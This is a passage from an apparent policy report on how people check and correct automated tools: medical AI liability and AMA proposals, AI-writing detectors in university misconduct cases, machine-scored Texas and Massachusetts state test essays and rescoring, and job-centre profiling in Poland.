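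In November, the AMA's delegates went further and called for federal and state laws to shield doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient, Bettelheim reports. Developers would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations. A hospital, insurer or vendor that required doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors. The policy would also protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

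The case for the shield is good where doctors cannot see the error, because the threat of a lawsuit would not enable them to catch it. The AMA gives the example of an AI that recommends a plausible treatment based on an outdated diagnosis or incomplete lab results, when the doctor may have no way to verify what data it used. Bettelheim reports that legal and medical experts also warn that a triage system might misjudge how ill a patient is without the attending doctor knowing.

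Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring AI systems' performance, because hospitals find it hard to detect flaws in software whose workings they cannot see. The device makers' trade group, AdvaMed, wants the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices. It opposes requirements to monitor products already on sale if those requirements add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. These positions leave open who would collect the data on a system's errors that a court needs to decide whether the system was defective or the doctor careless.

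Two doctors, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, think the profession should be wary of giving up responsibility. They argue that a clinician who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system with nothing at stake, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Their argument mainly concerns treatment decisions, where the technically correct answer may not suit a patient's circumstances and someone must take responsibility for departing from it. They add that clinicians own a decision only if they still reason about it. This condition limits their argument, since a doctor responsible for an AI triage decision they never saw has a stake in the result but no chance to reason about it.

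The AMA itself has endorsed part of this view. In August 2026, it and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework under which physicians remain ultimately responsible for decisions that reflect their patients' goals, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. This does not directly contradict the call for a liability shield, because a physician can be professionally responsible for a decision without being legally liable for it. But it makes the shield harder to justify to patients, who may wonder why a doctor who insists on making the final decision should not be liable for it.

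### Would a shield weaken checking?

A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation can currently lose a lawsuit, which gives the doctor a reason to check it. A liability shield would remove some or all of that reason. Its effect on behaviour depends on how much doctors now check because they fear lawsuits, and on which decisions the shield covers.

The legal reason to check any one output may already be weak. Suppose that 4 per cent of recommendations are wrong, roughly the share of AI Consult's red alerts that the Kenyan panel considered unsafe or inappropriate. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that one in 500 wrong recommendations a doctor follows leads to a claim. The doctor would face one claim for every 12,500 recommendations followed. If each check took a minute, the doctor would spend more than 200 hours on checking to avoid that claim. A busy doctor notices the lost minute at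 every check but may never face a lawsuit.

The survey of breast radiologists suggests that doctors may still fear a lawsuit far more than its probability justifies. Malpractice insurance usually pays the damages, but the doctor still faces the accusation and months of preparing a defence. A shield that prevented the claim altogether could therefore change behaviour more than one would expect from the money at stake. Bonus payments did not consistently improve checking in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, but a small bonus for online workers is very different from a malpractice suit.

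The experiments suggest that doctors already face pressure to accept the AI's output. Legal protection only for doctors who follow the AI would increase that pressure, because a doctor with doubts could avoid all legal risk by agreeing. Protecting only doctors who reject it would offset the extra blame for dismissing a correct alert and might reduce unnecessary tests. But it would also protect radiologists who dismiss alerts at a glance, as the breast specialists Lebovitz and colleagues observed often did.

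The AMA wants both protections, which would leave doctors with little legal reason to prefer one answer over the other. That could be an improvement if it let them follow their judgement, but it would also give them less legal reason to form that judgement carefully. The incentive to check would then have to come from their conscience, their employer and the medical regulator.

The AMA's proposal covers doctors who use a product "as intended". If the instructions tell the radiologist to read the scan independently first, a radiologist who skipped that step would lose the protection. The protection also depends on what counts as "defective". An AI that misses the expected share of brain bleeds is working normally, so a court might decide that such a miss is not a defect. The doctor could then remain liable for the most common kind of AI error and be protected only when the product has a rarer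 fault.

Conditional legal protection would preserve more of the incentive. Lawmakers could fully protect doctors when the hospital required them to use the system and they could not see the data it used. When doctors could examine the evidence, as radiologists can, the law could protect them only if they had made a genuine assessment, whether they then accepted or rejected the output. A radiologist might show this by recording an opinion before opening the AI's result, then giving a short reason for any disagreement with it. Hospitals would have to check some of these records against the scans, because doctors can learn to write a sentence that protects them without looking at the scan again.

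## Lecturers and AI-writing detectors in misconduct cases

A lecturer who doubts an AI-writing detector's result can reread the essay, as a radiologist who doubts an AI's finding can look at the scan again, but the text of an essay alone seldom shows who wrote it. If the lecturer still reports the student for misconduct, the student may in practice have to prove that the work is their own.

### What the lecturer sees

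Many universities collect assignments through Turnitin, whose software has long compared students' work with existing texts. Its similarity report shows matching passages beside their sources, so a lecturer can read both and judge whether the student copied.

In 2023 Turnitin added an AI detector, which looks for highly predictable language. University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* explains that the company trained it on AI-generated text and on academic writing from its own archive. The detector gives the lecturer a percentage and highlights the suspect passages, but there is no source to compare them with. Colorado State University's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool* lists the lack of a source among the university's reasons for not adopting the detector. Students cannot see the report unless a staff member shares it, according to University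 of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection*.

The percentage is also easy to misread. A score of 84 means that the software classed 84 per cent of the text as AI-written, not that there is an 84 per cent chance the student cheated.

Lecturers cannot change a detector's score, but they can override it by taking no action. To do that well, they need other evidence. The Australian Catholic University's guidance for lecturers, *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, lists signs of AI use: invented references and quotations, factual errors, slightly off-topic material, very short editing times and an absence of typing errors. Lecturers can check whether a reference exists, but the other signs are weaker because honest students also stray off topic, and those who use a spellchecker make few typing errors.

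### Australian Catholic University

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports, citing internal documents, that the Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of them related to AI. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called these figures "substantially overstated". She said that the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that AI was involved in about half of the confirmed breaches.

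The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. If 90 per cent of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only about 600 did not. If those 600 accounted for half of the confirmed breaches, there were at most 1,200 breaches in all, and more than half of the referrals were neither confirmed as breaches nor dismissed. Some may have ended in a finding of "poor academic practice", which ACU uses for minor cases, and investigators may have reclassified others. Otherwise, at least one of the figures is wrong. The dismissal rate also does not show how many students were innocent, because a university may drop a case against a guilty student for lack of evidence or find against an innocent student who could not produce evidence.

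Madeleine, a nursing student, waited six months for the university to clear her. Meanwhile her transcript showed "results withheld", which she believes contributed to her missing out on a graduate post. Integrity officers asked students for handwritten and typed notes and their internet search histories. A trainee paramedic supplied dozens of pages in response to a report that had highlighted 84 per cent of an essay. When the student asked for the university's other evidence, it sent the same essay without the highlighting. "They don't have a search warrant," the student told Bergin, but the prospect of repeating a unit made it hard to refuse the university's requests.

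Broadley said that ACU no longer asks for search histories, that investigations "were not always as timely as they should have been", and that the university regretted the effect on some students. She also said ACU had immediately dismissed any case that rested only on the detector. ACU had warned lecturers about false positives in May 2023, in its *Turnitin AI detection false positive risks*, and in August 2024 it told them it would dismiss referrals with no sign of AI use beyond the detector's result. But the emails and documents Bergin obtained indicate that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Both accounts could be partly true if lecturers met the rule by adding one or two weak signs of AI use to the detector's score.

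ACU (2025) announced in March 2025 that it would "pilot turning off" the detector from the 17th, while keeping the similarity report. Bergin reports that the university had known of problems with the detector for more than a year.

### How many flagged students are innocent

A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest essays would flag 100 out of 10,000. As with sepsis alerts, the share of flags that are false depends on how common real cases are. The table assumes that the detector catches 80 per cent of the essays that students had AI write in breach of the rules.

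| AI-written essays submitted alongside 10,000 honest ones | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flagged essays that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 100 | 56% |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 20% |
| 2,500 | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 100 | 1% |

Where cheating is common, nearly every flag is correct, but the same 100 honest students are still accused. They may find it harder to defend themselves, because a lecturer who has seen 80 correct flags in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be false. Automation bias can develop in this way even when the tool is accurate.

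Cheats can also disguise their work. If 500 students cheated but most reworded the text, so that the detector caught only 20 per cent of them, it would flag 100 cheats. It would still flag 100 honest students, who have no reason to disguise anything, so half of those flagged would be honest instead of a fifth.

It is hard to say which row describes a real university. CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) gives a high figure for AI use but notes that a high score could reflect use the student had disclosed. A detector can therefore correctly flag AI use by a student who broke no rule.

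The risk of a false flag also adds up over a degree. A student who submits 30 honest essays, each with a 1 per cent risk, has about a 26 per cent chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. The errors are probably not independent, because a detector responds to style and a student's style is fairly stable. Fewer students would then be falsely flagged, but some would be flagged repeatedly.

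### Accuracy in 2026

The best detectors now make few mistakes on clear cases. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial products, GPTZero and Pangram, on university application essays written before the release of ChatGPT. Very few were falsely labelled "AI". Both products also have a "mixed" label, and counting it as a sign of AI use produced more false flags. With GPTZero, counting mixed labels and also accepting lower-confidence results raised the false-flag rate about tenfold. The threshold a university chooses may therefore matter as much as the product it buys.

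*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that neither product misclassified any of 200 human-written texts, and that both caught all the AI-generated texts. However, a detector with a 1 per cent false-positive rate would still have about a 13 per cent chance of making no errors on 200 human-written texts. The human-written texts were also abstracts, encyclopaedia entries, Reddit posts and news articles rather than coursework.

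Detectors are less accurate when text has been reworded. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), most of Pangram's high scores for AI text disappeared after the text was reworded to make it seem human. GPTZero's scores also tended to be higher for texts with more long words and academic vocabulary. The correlations were moderate, at around 0.3, and part of the reason may be that AI-written text contains more such words. But universities teach students to write this way, so the pattern is a problem when the tool is used to assess coursework.

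The two products also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared them on 1,000 news articles. Of the 500 that Pangram had labelled AI-written, GPTZero labelled 108 human. Of the 500 that Pangram had labelled human, GPTZero labelled only 10 AI or mixed. A second detector may therefore help raise doubts about a flag, though the comparison can't show which detector was right because nobody knew who had written the articles.

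These results do not directly measure Turnitin's detector, which was the one in the ACU case, or replace tests on particular groups of students. Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, cites a 2023 Stanford study in which seven detectors misclassified over 61 per cent of essays by non-native English speakers. The study is a poor guide to today's error rates, but a university that uses a detector on international students should know whether the gap in error rates between native and non-native speakers has closed.

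### What adjudicators and courts have accepted

In England and Wales, students who have exhausted their university's own procedures can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). The OIA cannot overrule academic judgement, but it can find that a university acted unfairly and recommend that the university decide the case again. In July 2025 it published six anonymised summaries of complaints involving AI, five of them from students accused of misconduct. Of those five, the OIA upheld two in full and one in part, one was settled, and one was rejected.

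Under the OIA's *Casework note*, published with the summaries, the university must prove on the balance of probability that the student broke the rules. The academics deciding the case should understand the detector's strengths and limits and weigh its result against other evidence. They should show the student everything they rely on, ask about notes and drafts, consider whether disability or a first language other than English has influenced their suspicions, and give reasons for the finding and the penalty.

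In a case described in OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, a panel considered more than the detector's result, but the OIA still upheld the student's complaint. The panel read the autistic student's essay and compared it with the student's other work, but it did not share some of that work with the student or properly consider the student's planning notes. The same software had flagged an earlier essay by the student, and the university had accepted that no AI was involved. After the OIA's decision, the university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

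Two cases centred on an oral examination, or viva. In one, the university relied on the viva alone, without showing an international student the evidence beforehand or asking how the student had worked on the assignment. The OIA upheld the complaint. The student also objected that a long gap between submission and viva made the work harder to remember. In the other case, the student said in the viva that they had used Google to find synonyms, and the university treated this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA found no such admission in the transcript. It also criticised the university for not considering whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers, but accepted a separate finding of collusion.

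Even invented references do not settle a case if the student offers an explanation. One postgraduate blamed muddled notes and supplied the correct sources and earlier drafts. The OIA was concerned that the university had not explained why it found this unpersuasive, and the university offered to reconsider. The accused student whose complaint failed had not declared any AI use on the dissertation submission form but admitted to it in a viva. The OIA was satisfied in that case because the university had also considered draft notes and the student's written and spoken responses.

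In the sixth case, an MBA student used a detector to argue that a marker's feedback was partly AI-written. The university replied that detectors were not conclusive, and the OIA agreed that the marker's own account of the marking deserved more weight. Students accused because of a detector result could reasonably ask for their own accounts of their work to be given more weight too.

The summaries show what the OIA expects, but they cannot show how often universities get these cases wrong. The OIA rejected 61 per cent of the academic disciplinary complaints it closed in 2025, and its *Annual Report 2025* notes that casework involving generative AI had not grown rapidly. Students who receive a light penalty may also decide not to complain.

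*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), an American ruling, shows what can happen when it is unclear who decides a misconduct case. Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, submitted an essay that Turnitin scored as 100 per cent AI-generated. His parents ran it through two other detectors, which gave 0 per cent. According to the ruling, the professor reported the essay expecting the integrity office to reach its own decision, but the office told Newby that the professor had found him responsible. The professor then wrote to Newby that the system seemed to treat students as responsible by default unless they contested the claim again. Newby appealed, and the same officer who had issued the decision rejected the appeal.

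The judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. She ruled that the professor's email undermined the charge, that the university had ignored the other detectors' results, and that it had denied Newby an adviser and a meaningful appeal. She did not have to decide who wrote the essay. The original penalty was a plagiarism workshop, and the family told Newsday that it had spent six figures on legal costs, which few students could afford.

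Universities can still win these cases when they have evidence that others can check. Gulf News' *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* (2026) reports that Dubai's Court of Cassation upheld a master's student's dismissal in October 2026. A court-appointed expert had found nonexistent legal rulings in the thesis. The student argued that detectors were unreliable, but the court held that doubts about the software did not invalidate the expert's evidence.

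### A prompt for a conversation

Supporters of detectors mostly accept that a score alone does not prove misconduct. The University of Melbourne, which has kept Turnitin's tool, says a high score does not automatically lead to an allegation, though critics often assume it does. An opinion article in CFOtech Australia compares detectors to medical screening and airport metal detectors, which people use despite false alarms because a further check follows. It adds that students who know a detector is in use must weigh the risk of being caught.

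Comparing an AI-writing detector to medical screening is reasonable if the follow-up check is good. A woman recalled after breast screening can have a biopsy, but there is no test of similar quality for authorship. A lecturer can ask why the student chose an argument or what a source says, and a student who wrote the essay last week should usually be able to answer. A student who wrote it months ago may not be able to, and a student who cheated can study the text if given a few days' notice.

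A conversation can also produce misleading evidence, as it did for the student who looked up synonyms. Black Enterprise's *LSU Community Is In Shambles Due To AI ‘Cheating’ Allegations* reports that Sarah, a student at Louisiana State University, said she had admitted using AI because an appeal would have delayed the grades she needed for a scholarship. A lecturer who believed such an admission would count the detector's flag as correct and trust the next one more.

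A detector score works best as a prompt for conversation if the lecturer has not yet accused anyone. Lecturers could read the essay and note any concerns before opening the score, then ask about the work without mentioning misconduct. A department could also hold the same short conversation with a random sample of unflagged students. That would make an invitation less alarming, and if unflagged students did just as badly in these conversations, the department would learn that the detector was not helping it choose whom to question.

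This takes time that lecturers may not have. In the discussion below Aformeziem's article, Charles Knight argues that universities keep take-home essays because they are cheap to run at scale. Another commenter, John Milliken, warns that relying heavily on a detector reverses the burden of proof, since a student can hardly explain why their prose resembles a statistical pattern. A written rule that the university must prove its case helps only partly, because in practice students are much safer if they kept their drafts.

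### Universities that turned detectors off

Several universities have stopped using AI-writing detectors. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites unreliability and bias against students whose first language is not English. Curtin University (2025) disabled AI detection for 2026 but kept the text-matching checks. Aformeziem says British universities have not done the same, and wants them to stop using detectors as primary evidence and rely more on staged submissions and oral defences.

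Lecturers can make unverifiable accusations without any software. Randfield (2026) reports in *Increased academic misconduct cases attributed to AI use* that a student at Toronto Metropolitan University said her professor had accused her partly because her language and ideas were too complex. The university's integrity office considers detectors ineffective. The university's ombudsperson also found that some instructors had penalised students without referring them to that office, so nobody reviewed the instructors' suspicions.

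Universities are under growing pressure to act on AI use. On 11 November 2026 the Office for Students, which regulates English universities, published research suggesting that unsupervised written work is becoming a less reliable measure of what students know. Universities that cannot assess students reliably may face financial penalties, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence vs. Universities* (2026). A university could respond by accusing more students or by changing its assessments. Supervised exams and oral defences take more staff time than a detector, but they let a lecturer judge what the student knows without guessing who wrote an essay.

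## Teachers and school districts correcting machine-scored essays

When a computer scores pupils' essays in the Texas state tests, the score counts unless somebody gets it changed. Teachers first see the score when the state releases the results, and can then only ask the school district to request a second score from a human. By contrast, a lecturer who distrusts an AI-writing detector can choose not to act on its result, and Eedi's tutors approved each message before a pupil saw it.

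### How Texas scores written answers

Texas pupils take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness, or STAAR, every year from third grade, at about age eight, into high school. After a redesign in 2023, the tests required six to seven times as many written answers. That December the Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, began using an *automated scoring engine*, software that finds patterns in answers already scored by people and predicts the score a person would give a new answer.

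The agency trains the engine separately for each question. It trained the engine on about 3,000 answers that had gone through two rounds of human scoring, according to The Texas Tribune. An essay can earn up to three points for developing and organising ideas and up to two for language conventions. Before the agency uses the engine for live scoring of a question, the engine's scores must match those of human scorers as often as human scorers' scores match one another, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).

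The engine scores every answer written in English, and the agency then sends at least a quarter of them to human scorers. Some are a random sample to check the engine. Others are answers the engine marks as low confidence, often because they fall between two scores. Humans also score unusual answers, such as those with words that did not appear in the training set. When a human scores an answer, that score stands. Only humans score the tests taken in Spanish.

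Before the tests, teachers sit on committees that review the questions and choose the sample answers that define each score. But they do not score their own pupils' tests and cannot edit a result. A request for rescoring is more like an appeal, which is also available to older Australians who dispute their aged care classification.

Scoring software trained on one essay question must be trained again before it can score another. Gibson (2024), in *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays*, reports that New Hampshire returned to human scoring for a year because its contractor had not yet trained the software on a batch of new questions.

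### A fault in Massachusetts

In 2025 a technical fault produced wrong scores for about 1,400 of some 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts state tests, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. A teacher at Reilly Elementary School in the city of Lowell noticed in mid-July that some scores did not match the essays, and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, re-read three of them. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had scored 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6. After the state's education department learned of the problem, its contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored.

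The department said the fault had affected an average of one or two pupils in each of 145 districts, but the total of 1,400 essays works out to nearly ten per district. Perhaps most districts had one or two and a few had many more. ClassCloud, a technology vendor, says in its newsletter that Crocker-Roberge personally reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that the software had penalised pupils for quoting the passage without quotation marks.

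Cognia and the department both had a duty to find the fault. The department monitors all scoring, human and automated, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. In grades 3 to 8, human scorers also score 10 per cent of the essays scored by the computer. If that sample was random, it should have included about 140 of the 1,400 faulty scores. But those 140 would have been only about 0.2 per cent of the roughly 75,000 double-scored essays, so they would hardly have changed the overall agreement rate. Checking each large gap between the two scores would have been a better way to catch an essay that the computer gave 0 and a human would give 6.

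The department's remaining safeguard was to send districts preliminary results and ask them to report discrepancies. Massachusetts DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) allowed six days for this in August, although Lowell evidently had results by mid-July. The safeguard worked because a teacher who had no part in the scoring knew how well the students could write and found a zero implausible. It would probably not have caught an error that took one point off every essay.

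After one teacher doubted the scores, the contractor looked for the cause and rescored every affected essay across the state. In Texas, a successful rescoring request normally corrects only the test the district sent.

### What a correction costs

Texas districts pay $50 for each test they send for rescoring, but the state education agency waives the fee if the score improves. A human rescores the test, and the score can rise or stay the same but never fall. The Dallas school district requested rescoring of more than 4,600 answers in 2024, and about 43 per cent gained points. In 2025 it sent 5,420 tests, and 35 per cent received higher scores, according to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025).

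Arlington ISD, a school district near Dallas, asked for 4,370 tests to be rescored in 2025. Scores rose on a quarter of the tests from grades 3 to 8 and 16 per cent of those from high school. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal*, citing the broadcaster WFAA, puts the cost at over $200,000, while CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* puts it at more than $170,000. The difference is probably because the fee is waived when a score improves. At $50 each, 4,370 requests come to $218,500. Arlington ISD's *Accountability Update* reports 935 improved scores, and subtracting their fees leaves $171,750.

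On that lower figure, Arlington paid about $39 for each test it sent and $184 for each score it corrected. On a bill of $200,000, the costs would be about $46 and $214. The corrections moved 616 pupils up a performance level and enabled 39 to meet a graduation requirement, so many corrections made little practical difference. On the lower figure, Arlington paid about $279 for each change of level.

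The table applies the same calculation, $50 for each test whose score did not improve, to other requests. It leaves out the time staff spent choosing the tests.

| Who asked | Tests sent | Scores raised | Estimated fees | Fees per score raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% | $176,000 | $93 |
| Arlington, 2025 | 4,370 | 21% | $172,000 | $184 |
| Alpine, 2025 | 79 | 37% | $2,500 | $86 |
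| Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, 2026 | 597 | 24% | $23,000 | $157 |
| All Texas reading tests, 2026 | 64,489 | 21% | $2.6 million | $192 |

The $50 fee is far higher than the cost of ordinary human scoring. The state estimates that scoring everything by hand would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. Pupils wrote about 15.8 million answers in 2024, and the engine alone scored roughly three quarters of them, so the extra cost would be about $1.30 to $1.70 for each of those answers. A test contains several written answers, and each request takes some administration, but $50 still looks more like a way to discourage weak requests than a charge for the scorer's time.

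### Who gets a second score

Parents can also ask for a rescore, but the district has to submit the request. Ben Jones, principal of Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, thought few parents at the school would risk $50, because most of its pupils come from low-income families. The district took the risk for 59 pupils. Scores rose for 22, and seven went from failing their English test to passing it. Some of those seven avoided a remedial class, and one could stay in the basketball team's sports period.

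More than 250 districts and charter school networks asked for rescores in 2026, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). Texas has about 1,200 districts and networks, so nearly four in five asked for none. Cost is one reason, but North East, a district in San Antonio, reviewed its scores and decided that requests would not improve them or its school ratings.

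Districts that do request rescoring have a financial reason to be selective. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) reports that Northside, also in San Antonio, used internal modelling to choose schools and then sent 60 tests from one of them. Three reached a higher performance level. Somerset sent only four tests, and three rose. A district that wants better ratings will concentrate on pupils just below a cut-off. It has little reason to spend $50 on a pupil whose essay deserves two more points but who would stay at the same level, even though that score is just as wrong.

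### Why rescored tests do not give an error rate

Districts send essays for rescoring when the scores look wrong, so the share of rescored essays whose scores rise is little guide to the accuracy of the other scores. Suppose a district has 10,000 essays, of which 500 have scores that are too low. If its teachers pick out 1,000 essays that include 350 of those 500, then 35 per cent of the rescored essays will rise, although only 5 per cent of all essays had low scores. A high share may mean that the scoring engine is bad or that the teachers chose well.

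The rule that scores cannot fall also inflates the rate of apparent errors. Two careful people often score an essay differently. If, for example, a second scorer agreed with the first on 60 per cent of essays and otherwise scored higher or lower equally often, a fifth of randomly chosen essays would gain points even if both scorers were equally good. Another fifth would get a lower score from the second scorer but keep the original, and nobody would count them as errors.

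State officials point out that rescoring changed less than 0.5 per cent of the total. This figure is misleading in the other direction, because almost nobody rescored the rest and it leaves out scores that were too high.

Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that humans had originally assigned 42 per cent of the more than 13,300 scores that rose in 2026. Districts therefore cannot treat every successful rescoring request as a computer error. If humans scored a quarter of all answers, their scores were about twice as likely as the engine's to rise later. However, the agency deliberately sends humans borderline and unusual answers, so this difference does not show that they are worse scorers.

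The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to dismiss. Dallas sent about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85 per cent received higher scores. Nearly 40 per cent gained four points or more on a 10-point scale. Statewide, scores rose on about 70 per cent of the third-grade tests that districts sent. Districts could achieve a high success rate by choosing the right tests to send, but ordinary disagreement between scorers would not usually produce such large gains. The agency told Alpine's superintendent that discrepancies reflect the scoring scale and the variability of judging writing, but that does not explain why third grade stood out.

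The agency could test the engine better than the districts can. It already has people score a random sample of machine-scored answers, and the agreement between their scores and the engine's is a fairer test than any set of appeals. For a stronger test, several experts could score the same answers without seeing the engine's scores, and the agency could then compare both the engine and the usual human scorers with the experts' consensus.

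### The court's view and the state's case

In August 2024, five districts sued to stop Texas from publishing school ratings, partly because of the scoring engine, and 28 more joined them. A lower court blocked the ratings. In *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), the Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed that decision and dismissed the case. The districts had described their success with rescoring, but Chief Justice Scott Brister replied that a rescore shows whether the engine and a human agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'"

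That is correct for any single essay, but the human's score always overrides the machine's. The state seems to regard human judgement as the better guide wherever it pays for a human score.

The court also did not find that the engine was accurate. It had to decide whether the education commissioner, Mike Morath, had exceeded his powers. State law leaves the tests' validity to independent experts, and a committee of them had approved the tests. Two of its members, Andrew Ho and James Pellegrino, testified for the state, and the districts called no testing expert to contradict them. An expert for the districts would have needed scoring data. One judge, dissenting in part, would have allowed a targeted search for it, but the majority thought the request could involve millions of answers.

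The state has a reasonable case for machine scoring on cost and speed. The law required a quarter of the points to come from questions that were not multiple choice, and results were due within 21 days. The agency said hand-scoring everything would take four to five times as many scorers. It told The Austin Chronicle that it had saved about $9.8 million net between 2023 and 2024, so the actual saving may be smaller than the estimate. Even if districts paid $2.6 million in rescoring fees in 2026, the public still saved money overall.

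Another advantage of the engine is consistency. It does not learn from one answer to the next, so the same essay should get the same score on Monday and Friday, whereas a tired human might score it differently. Ho, who advises Texas on its tests and so is not an outsider, testified that automated scoring does better than having another human look at an answer. Nobody at the hearing offered evidence against this. But a consistent scorer also repeats its mistakes on every similar essay. The agency says it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores the affected answers if the engine stops matching human scores. David DeMatthews, who studies education policy at the University of Texas at Austin, worries that such monitoring may not last because "people stop checking."

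### Small changes and school ratings

Texas gives every school and district a rating from A to F, based largely on STAAR results. If a school fails for five years in a row, the commissioner must close it or replace the district's elected board. In June 2026, eight districts were due to spend the next school year under state control, six of them because of repeated failing ratings, according to Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out* (2026). Alpine's superintendent, Michelle Rinehart, objected that the ratings don't account for error in the scores.

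In Arlington, a few hundred scores were enough to change school ratings. The district sent its requests on time in 2025, but the agency told it in July that a problem on the agency's side would keep the new scores out of the August ratings. Arlington appealed, and in December the agency wrote that "multiple Arlington ISD campuses received inaccurate A-F ratings", according to Arlington ISD (2025). Six schools went up a letter, including Berry Elementary, which moved from F to D. The district's overall score rose from 76 to 77.

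For nearly four months, the public saw ratings that the state later admitted were wrong, and the schools had to answer for them. An independent panel makes recommendations on appeals, but the final decision belongs to Morath, who heads the agency that scores the tests and issues the ratings, according to Texas Scorecard.

### Rescoring in 2026

Requests to rescore reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Allison Matney of the Texas Center for School Accountability attributes the increase to superintendents learning about the process from one another and the press. Checking has also become easier since spring 2026, when staff became able to download the written answers of a whole school or district at once (Texas Education Agency, 2025). Arlington ISD (2026), which calls human review a "standing practice", sent 3,268 answers for rescoring that year,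 and 22 per cent received higher scores.

Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has automatically rescored the essay, at its own expense, when a pupil's reading test is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). In Northside, this affected 23 per cent of reading tests in grades 3 to 8. Pupils this close to a cut-off no longer need their district to pay the fee. Some districts used the money they saved to have other tests rescored, and one requested rescores for pupils who were two points short. Dallas estimates that automatic and requested rescores together raised the ratings of five schools before the state published them.

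The largest correction of 2026 involved short typed answers, such as a single word or number, which the engine had not scored. In September, The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 pupils had gained credit after experts reviewed these answers. The agency gave the example of a pupil who typed "ferst" instead of "first", which the original answer rules might not accept. Nine schools and five districts got higher ratings without having to appeal. The agency found the answers in its annual review, which corrected about twice as many pupils' scores as all the districts' essay requests did that year.

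Three shorter tests will replace STAAR in the 2027–28 school year. From then on, House Bill 8 requires automatic human rescoring when a student's score is near a cut-off, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. The version of the bill described in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) also gives classroom teachers a part in setting the standards for scoring writing and keeps districts' right to request rescores. Pupils further from a cut-off will probably still need a teacher who notices the mistake and a district willing to request a rescore.

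## Caseworkers and jobseeker profiling in Poland and Austria

Staff in Polish job centres could change a computer's result themselves, whereas a Texas teacher who doubts an essay score has to persuade the school district to request another. Even so, the Polish staff changed the result in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Austria planned a similar system, but its data protection authority banned it before the national launch. The courts then took five years to decide whether the advisers' right to disagree with the system made it lawful.

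### Three profiles in Poland

From 2014, Polish job centres had to assign every registered unemployed person to one of three "profiles of assistance", which determined what help the person could apply for. The descriptions in the table come from the government's later memorandum to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, and the shares come from HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018).

| Profile | Intended for | Help available | Share of unemployed people |
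|---|---|---|---|
| I | Independent, active people | Mainly job offers; training, vouchers or start-up money where justified | 2% |
| II | People who need intensive support | Almost every service the job centre offers | 65% |
| III | People furthest from work and at risk of social exclusion | Special programmes, outsourced services, supported employment | 33% |

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that most people in profile III were offered nothing, because job centres hardly ever launched the special programmes meant for them and outsourced services were scarce. Refusing to be profiled was worse, because people lost their registration as unemployed for 120 days after a first refusal.

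The software based the profile on 24 questions. Eight answers, including age, sex, education and disability, came from existing records, and an official called a client counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview. Each answer earned points, and a formula combined the points into one measure of the person's distance from the labour market and another of their readiness to work. Fixed cut-offs then determined the profile.

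Counsellors asked the questions as if they were open, but had to match each reply to a list of answers that the unemployed person could not see. The ministry recommended hiding the list so that people could not game the system. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 listed answers, but they did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor entered "too much competition" for a homeless person whose only problem seemed to be the lack of an address. People also gave conditional answers, such as that they would commute three hours a day if the pay was good enough, and the counsellor had to decide whether that counted as a yes.

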